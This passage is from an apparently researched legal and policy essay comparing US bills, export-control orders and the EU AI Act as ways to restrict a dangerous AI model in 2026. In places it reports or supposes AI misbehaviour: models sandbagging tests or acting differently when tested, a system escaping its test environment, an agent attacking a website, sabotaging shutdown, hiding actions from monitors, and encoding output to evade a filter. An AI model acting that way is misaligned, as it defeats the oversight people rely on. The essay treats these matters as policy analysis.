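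Customers could try to sue too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users lacked standing to sue over official pressure on the platforms, because they hadn't shown that the pressure caused the platforms' decisions. OpenAI's customers could show this more easily, since the company announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. But they lost only 13 days of access, and they would have to persuade a judge that the same thing was likely to happen to them again.

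The larger obstacle is that the developers have little reason to sue. OpenAI was able to release its model in less than two weeks, faster than almost any court would have acted, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. The distributor in *Bantam Books* didn't sue either, but the publishers did because they had lost sales and had no relationship with the commission to protect. Smaller AI companies that officials exclude from early access might have a similar motive, if they could find out about the exclusion.

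### How much has to be secret

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document keeps changing, according to The Daily Signal. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous and which it has overlooked. A developer could train a model on the published tasks, or train it to fail them. Publishing even the threshold alone would tempt companies to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with the chips it designed for China.

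Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute agreed that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy makes this argument most fully. Export controls already combine published thresholds with classified assessment methods. The government could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, so that a developer could predict before training ended whether its model would qualify.

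Suppose the published rule covered any model that takes over a simulated company network in at least 30% of 100 attempts. The government would keep its test networks secret and replace them regularly, so a developer couldn't train on them. The developer could still build its own networks, find that its model succeeds 50% of the time, and plan for a review. It could also aim for 29%, but the rule is meant to let through a model that scores 29% on unfamiliar networks.

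This doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, whether or not the threshold is public. The developer's networks might also be much easier than the government's, which would make its prediction wrong. Officials would also have to keep revising a precise number. They could reasonably publish a description of the capability and give the exact number only to developers.

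An attacker would probably gain little from knowing when the review period starts, who can extend it, or how a developer can challenge a decision. The same goes for the annual figures De Mooy proposes on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The seven-page framework presumably covers at least some of these matters. Published rules and statistics would let outsiders see whether officials were applying a secret test consistently, even though they couldn't check its results themselves.

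Secrecy also puts start-ups at a disadvantage. They have to decide whether to volunteer for a process they can't read about, while a large developer that attended the August briefing can plan around the rules. Stan (2026) makes this point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and adds that the government largely left out open-source developers. A company that doesn't know the threshold may submit every model to be safe, which burdens a small firm more than a large one.

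Groups that rarely agree have asked the government to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns against regulation, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which warned that continued secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government.

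## July to December 2026: proposed procedures for restricting a model

After the June order, members of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote two bills setting out when the government may stop an AI model and what it owes the developer. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary restrict a model before it does any harm, but would then require evidence and a hearing. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown only after something had gone wrong. Neither had become law by early December, so the export rules behind the June order were still in force.

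### The bills' prospects

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. Both men had signed the June letter asking Lutnick what evidence he had. Obernolte introduced his bill on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

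Congress had new reasons to act by then. In Representative Lori Trahan's July announcement of the bill, Representative Erin Houchin said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In September, ten members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, wrote to House leaders urging them to move quickly after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

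House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes Congress's difficulty in legislating on AI partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

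Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the change could bring a federal standard. Trump could still veto a bill that sets one.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict a company's development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

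A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that isn't publicly available;
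- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

This standard is far more specific than the "unacceptable risk" in the export rules. An official would have to connect a bypass to a disaster of a stated size, and finding a few minor software flaws doesn't obviously lead to one. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and David Sacks had used almost the same words about the Fable 5 bypass.

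The definition also limits the comparison test. It excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic could therefore cite a textbook or a hacking forum, but not GPT-5.5. It might argue instead that help anyone can buy from GPT-5.5 is "publicly available" and so falls outside the weapons clause. The government would answer that the drafters had no reason to rule out foundation models in one clause if they meant to count them in another.

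A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that, without it, companies selling equally dangerous models could each defend their own by pointing to the rest, and the government could stop none of them. But restricting only one model would achieve very little, and section 8 doesn't require the secretary to restrict the others or explain why not. Anthropic could still argue that Fable 5 doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that other models make equally easy.

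The word "imminent" may add less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Taken literally, that definition covers any model that already poses a foreseeable and material risk, even if the disaster itself isn't close. A judge might require more urgency, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

### The provisional order

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The order would have to:

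- describe with reasonable particularity what creates the risk;
- state its preliminary basis and the restrictions it imposes;
- set a timetable for compliance;
- give the conditions for lifting it;
- describe any fix that would remove the danger.

The secretary's order could restrict only particular users or purposes, or allow sales to continue as long as the company keeps a specified safeguard in place. In June, officials could have let Anthropic keep selling Fable 5 with automated code review turned off, if that would have dealt with their concern.

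Normally the company would get notice, an opportunity to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before the order. The secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too imminent to allow them, but would have to explain why in writing with the order. The company would then get its opportunity to fix the problem promptly after the order. The bill sets no minimum time for any of these steps, so an official could give a company only an hour.

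Unless the secretary decides otherwise, a provisional order under the bill also covers modified versions of the model it names and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This stops a developer from relabelling a dangerous model to escape the order, but it could also restrict a much safer successor.

### The finding and the technical assessment

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary would need a final order with a full written finding, including its factual basis and main reasons.

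The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment for this finding using methods the secretary had already published, but section 8 doesn't require the secretary to publish any. A secretary who published none could rely on a single demonstration. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods. AISI's repeated network tests would be a reasonable starting point, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses could be used to measure added danger.

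Other parts of the bill would produce better evidence. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A new under secretary for AI security could also demand an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which is close to validating a capability claim. However, the secretary could issue an emergency order without an assessor's input, and would have to consult the under secretary but not obtain their agreement.

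### The hearing

The company would have ten days from receiving a provisional order to apply for a hearing. The secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application. The provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision unless a final order had replaced it, and no later than day 45.

A company that applied on the first day would therefore get a decision by day 30, and the provisional order could last no longer than 37 days. If the company waited until day 10 to apply, the decision might not come until day 40, and the order could last the full 45 days. Officials would also have a strong reason to meet the deadline, because the secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect. If they missed it, the restriction would end, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts.

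At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't specify how much evidence is adequate. The secretary would also choose the hearing officer, which falls short of the unbiased tribunal on Judge Friendly's list, but the hearing would still be much better than the June talks, in which nobody had to prove anything.

The company would also receive "all information on which the Secretary relied". This may be the bill's most generous provision, because it has no exception for classified evidence. The omission may be deliberate, since section 8 elsewhere allows redactions in published orders and classified annexes in reports to Congress. The government would almost certainly argue that the president still controls access to secrets, and officials might become careful about what they formally rely on. An explicit right to an unclassified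 summary, with access to the classified evidence for lawyers who have security clearances, would be less ambitious but easier to enforce.

### Final orders and the courts

A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. A provisional order, a final order and three renewals could together last 405 days. The company could ask the secretary at any time to lift an order, and the secretary would answer within 14 days and give written reasons for a refusal. The secretary would have to lift the order if its stated conditions were met or the imminent risk had passed.

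The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and the reasons for lifting an order, subject to redactions for trade secrets, safety or national security. Provisional orders could stay private. Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order, including provisional ones, within three days.

Ordinary court review would begin only after a final order. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies subject to export controls can't get that review. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days, but the order would remain in force unless the judge suspended it.

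The bill would bar courts from reviewing or pausing a provisional order until there is a final order, except on claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A claim that a particular order denied a company due process, or punished it for criticising the government, doesn't clearly fit that exception. A judge might read the exception broadly because of *Ralls*. Otherwise, a developer could have less access to a court in the first weeks than it has now, when it can at least bring constitutional claims against an export control.

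If a provisional order lapsed on day 45 and no final order had been issued, the company would never get ordinary review of the provisional order.

### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

The table applies these deadlines to the June order. The assumptions are that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were above the computing threshold, that Lutnick issued a provisional order on 12 June, and that Anthropic applied the same day for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.

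| Date | What happened | What the bill would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June (day 0) | After hours of calls, Anthropic gets a letter with no supporting facts | A written basis for the order, conditions for lifting it, and either notice or a written explanation for skipping notice |
| 15 June (day 3) | Anthropic's staff meet Commerce Department officials | A copy of the order and its basis for four congressional committees |
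| 26 June (day 14) | Lutnick lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 | A decision on Anthropic's request to lift the order, and written reasons for any partial lifting |
| 30 June (day 18) | Lutnick lifts the order | Written reasons, which he would have to publish, and notice to Congress within seven days |
| 12 July (day 30) | Both models are back on sale | A hearing decision |
| 19 July (day 37) | No order in force | The end of the provisional order, if the hearing decision came on day 30 and no final order followed |

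The order would have ended 12 days before the hearing decision was due. Court review would have been no faster. If Anthropic had skipped the hearing to get to court sooner, Lutnick could have issued a final order on 23 June, once the ten days for requesting a hearing had passed. If Anthropic had sued that day, the judge would have had until 3 July just to set a timetable.

So the bill might have done little to shorten the order. It would mainly have required Lutnick to put in writing, on the first day, whether the danger came from the bypass, foreign spies or weak government computers, and what would remove it. If he had named the bypass, Anthropic would have known that a better filter was enough. He would also have found it harder to ask for cooperation on future models, because the bill requires the secretary to lift an order once the risk has passed, regardless of what else the company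 has promised.

It's less clear whether the evidence would have been enough. A preliminary determination requires little evidence, and officials could have combined AISI's tests of the underlying model with Amazon's demonstration. For a final order, they would have needed to explain how the bypass could contribute to an attack costing over $1 billion. Nothing published about Amazon's report comes close to showing that. AISI's own bypass, which sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, would have been a better basis for the order.

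Customers would have gained little from the proposed procedures, because only the developer can ask for the hearing and section 8 gives companies like Legion LegalTech no notice and no chance to object. A customer might be able to challenge a final order in court, but the June order could have ended without a final order to challenge.

### An order about foreign spies

The sponsors tried to stop officials from using other laws to bypass section 8. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the section as the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on those grounds in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

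However, the rule covers only actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models. An intelligence service might use a model to steal documents without injuring anyone or damaging much property. That could be a serious national security problem, but it wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under the bill.

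The June letter, as written, would therefore probably have escaped the exclusivity rule. Anthropic's best response would have been to argue that officials had reasons the letter didn't state. Officials had spent the morning complaining about the bypass, and Sacks had publicly connected it to a cyber weapon. If a judge had concluded that the bypass was a substantial part of the reason for the letter, the letter would have been invalid. But Anthropic would have had to prove what motivated the officials, and officials in a later case could make that harder by saying less on the phone.

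Oddly, the government would then have to give a company reasons and a hearing when it feared a disaster, but could still use a private letter when it feared something milder. Congress could fix this by requiring the same procedure for any order that stops a developer from offering a model to the general public, while leaving BIS free to block sales to particular foreign buyers.

Informal requests raise a similar problem. The rule covers "any action" that has the effect of limiting deployment, which might include asking a company to delay a release. Officials who made such a request under the unpublished framework could say they were being cautious and didn't think a catastrophe was imminent.

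### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill targets models that act against their operators' wishes. It would apply to AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down.

The homeland security secretary, acting through the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, none of which counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing":

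- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

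Amazon's bypass almost certainly wouldn't have qualified under the bill, which excludes what researchers find while testing a model, as Amazon's apparently were. Even outside a test, a model that helps a hacker find a flaw is doing what its user asked, and it hasn't removed its own safety restrictions if the user got around them.

Some bypasses are harder to classify. If a user told a model to write its answers in a code that the developer's filter couldn't read, the model would arguably be concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, though nothing published suggests that Amazon's technique worked this way. A model that breaks out of a test, like the one Houchin described, is also hard to classify, because it starts inside structured testing and finishes outside it. A sensible reading would count what it does after it escapes.

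Suppose the secretary had nevertheless decided on 12 June that Fable 5 had caused an incident. The order could have taken effect at once, without notice or a hearing. Anthropic would have had 48 hours, until the evening of 14 June, to ask for reconsideration. The secretary would then have had five days to answer, so Anthropic would have known the result by 19 June, 11 days before the June order actually ended. But if the secretary hadn't answered, the request would have been treated as refused, and Anthropic could have lost without being given a reason.

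Anthropic could also have gone straight to the D.C. Circuit, and would have had until 11 August to file. This immediate access to court is the bill's main advantage over the FRONTIER Act, which would keep most claims out of court for weeks. But the court would have had less to review, because the bill doesn't require the secretary to give the company written reasons, disclose evidence or set an end date. The secretary would have to act in proportion to the incident and report the reasons to Congress, and the company would have to tell its users about the order as far as practicable.

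Passing this bill wouldn't have stopped the June order either, because the bill has no exclusivity rule. The Commerce Department could have found that no incident had occurred and still sent the same export-control letter.

### What the European Union can do

The EU already has a law for restricting a model, the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission could not have used these powers in June, but it could use them in a future case like that of Fable 5.

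Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. An official panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. When it requests access, it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

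Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Anthropic's dispute ended in a similar but less formal way.

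The evidence rules also have a gap here. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't expressly attach that condition to a recall, which must only be "necessary and appropriate". Requiring better evidence for a new filter than for taking the whole model off the market would be strange, and an EU court would probably expect a recall to have solid support, but the text leaves room to argue otherwise.

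Article 94 gives these providers the same procedural rights as manufacturers of ordinary products. If the Commission had sent Anthropic a proposed restriction on 12 June, Anthropic would have had ten working days to reply, until 26 June, unless the case was urgent.

The European system is better designed for a dispute about capability because it lets the regulator test the model itself before restricting it. It isn't obviously faster or more lenient. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, but doing so doesn't automatically suspend it.

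### Fears of delay and fears of licensing

Some critics worry that procedure will slow the government in a real emergency, and Loveless defended the June order on similar grounds. A safety group had already complained that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

This objection is much stronger against Lieu's bill. If intelligence agencies learned that criminals were about to use a bypass against hospitals, the homeland security secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting. For harm that a model's operator didn't intend, that could mean waiting for ten deaths. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act the same evening, without a technical assessment. Someone would have to write down why there was no time for notice, but a government that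 can draft a letter can do that.

The delay objection is stronger later in the process. Officials might need more than 45 days to test a model properly, particularly if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Congress could therefore let a judge extend a provisional order once, for a short time. Officials might also drop a justified order rather than show a source's information to the company, which is a reason to allow unclassified summaries.

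Other critics fear that an emergency power will turn into a licensing system. Section 8 lets the secretary attach conditions to the sale of a model and renew them every 90 days, and it covers training and internal use as well as release. A secretary could issue a series of orders requiring approval for nearly everything a company did with its best model. The written findings and court review would make this difficult, but a company that needs to launch quickly may give in before either one helps.

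Section 8 lets the secretary restrict a model for some people and not others, so the Center for American Progress's objection to officials secretly choosing who gets early access would apply here too. The public could see those choices in a final order, apart from any redactions, but not in a provisional one. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to treat similar models alike, which was the Cato Institute's complaint about the June order.

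Before the dispute, Amodei had argued for a more gradual approach in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Congress would start with transparency rules and add narrower restrictions as evidence of specific dangers appeared. This reduces the risk of badly designed licensing rules, but a dangerous model might arrive before Congress has passed those restrictions. The FRONTIER Act combines transparency and restriction by requiring companies to publish their safety plans and giving the secretary an emergency power in the meantime.

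Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted improvements, according to Capitol Releases. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill would displace state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that it drops the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. Employees could report a danger to the under secretary, but the bill wouldn't stop their employer from firing them for it. That omission could weaken the evidence for emergency orders, because a developer's staff often know best what an unreleased model can do.

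### The procedures compared

| | June order, under export law | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Bill | Bill | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Ground for restriction | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or emerging technology | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Measure is necessary and appropriate |
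| Technical test | None required | Required for a full finding, but only if the secretary has published methods | None required | Required before demanding risk reduction; not expressly required for a recall |
| Notice before the restriction | None required | Yes, unless there is no time | None required | Normally 10 working days, unless urgent |
| Evidence shown to the developer | None required by statute | Everything the secretary relied on, if there is a hearing | None required | Exact grounds for the measure |
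| First decision on an objection | No deadline | 14 days on a request to lift; 30 days after applying for a hearing | 5 days; silence means refusal | No fixed number of days |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None | None fixed |
| Court review | Mainly constitutional and ultra vires claims | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Immediately, in the D.C. Circuit | EU General Court, normally within two months |
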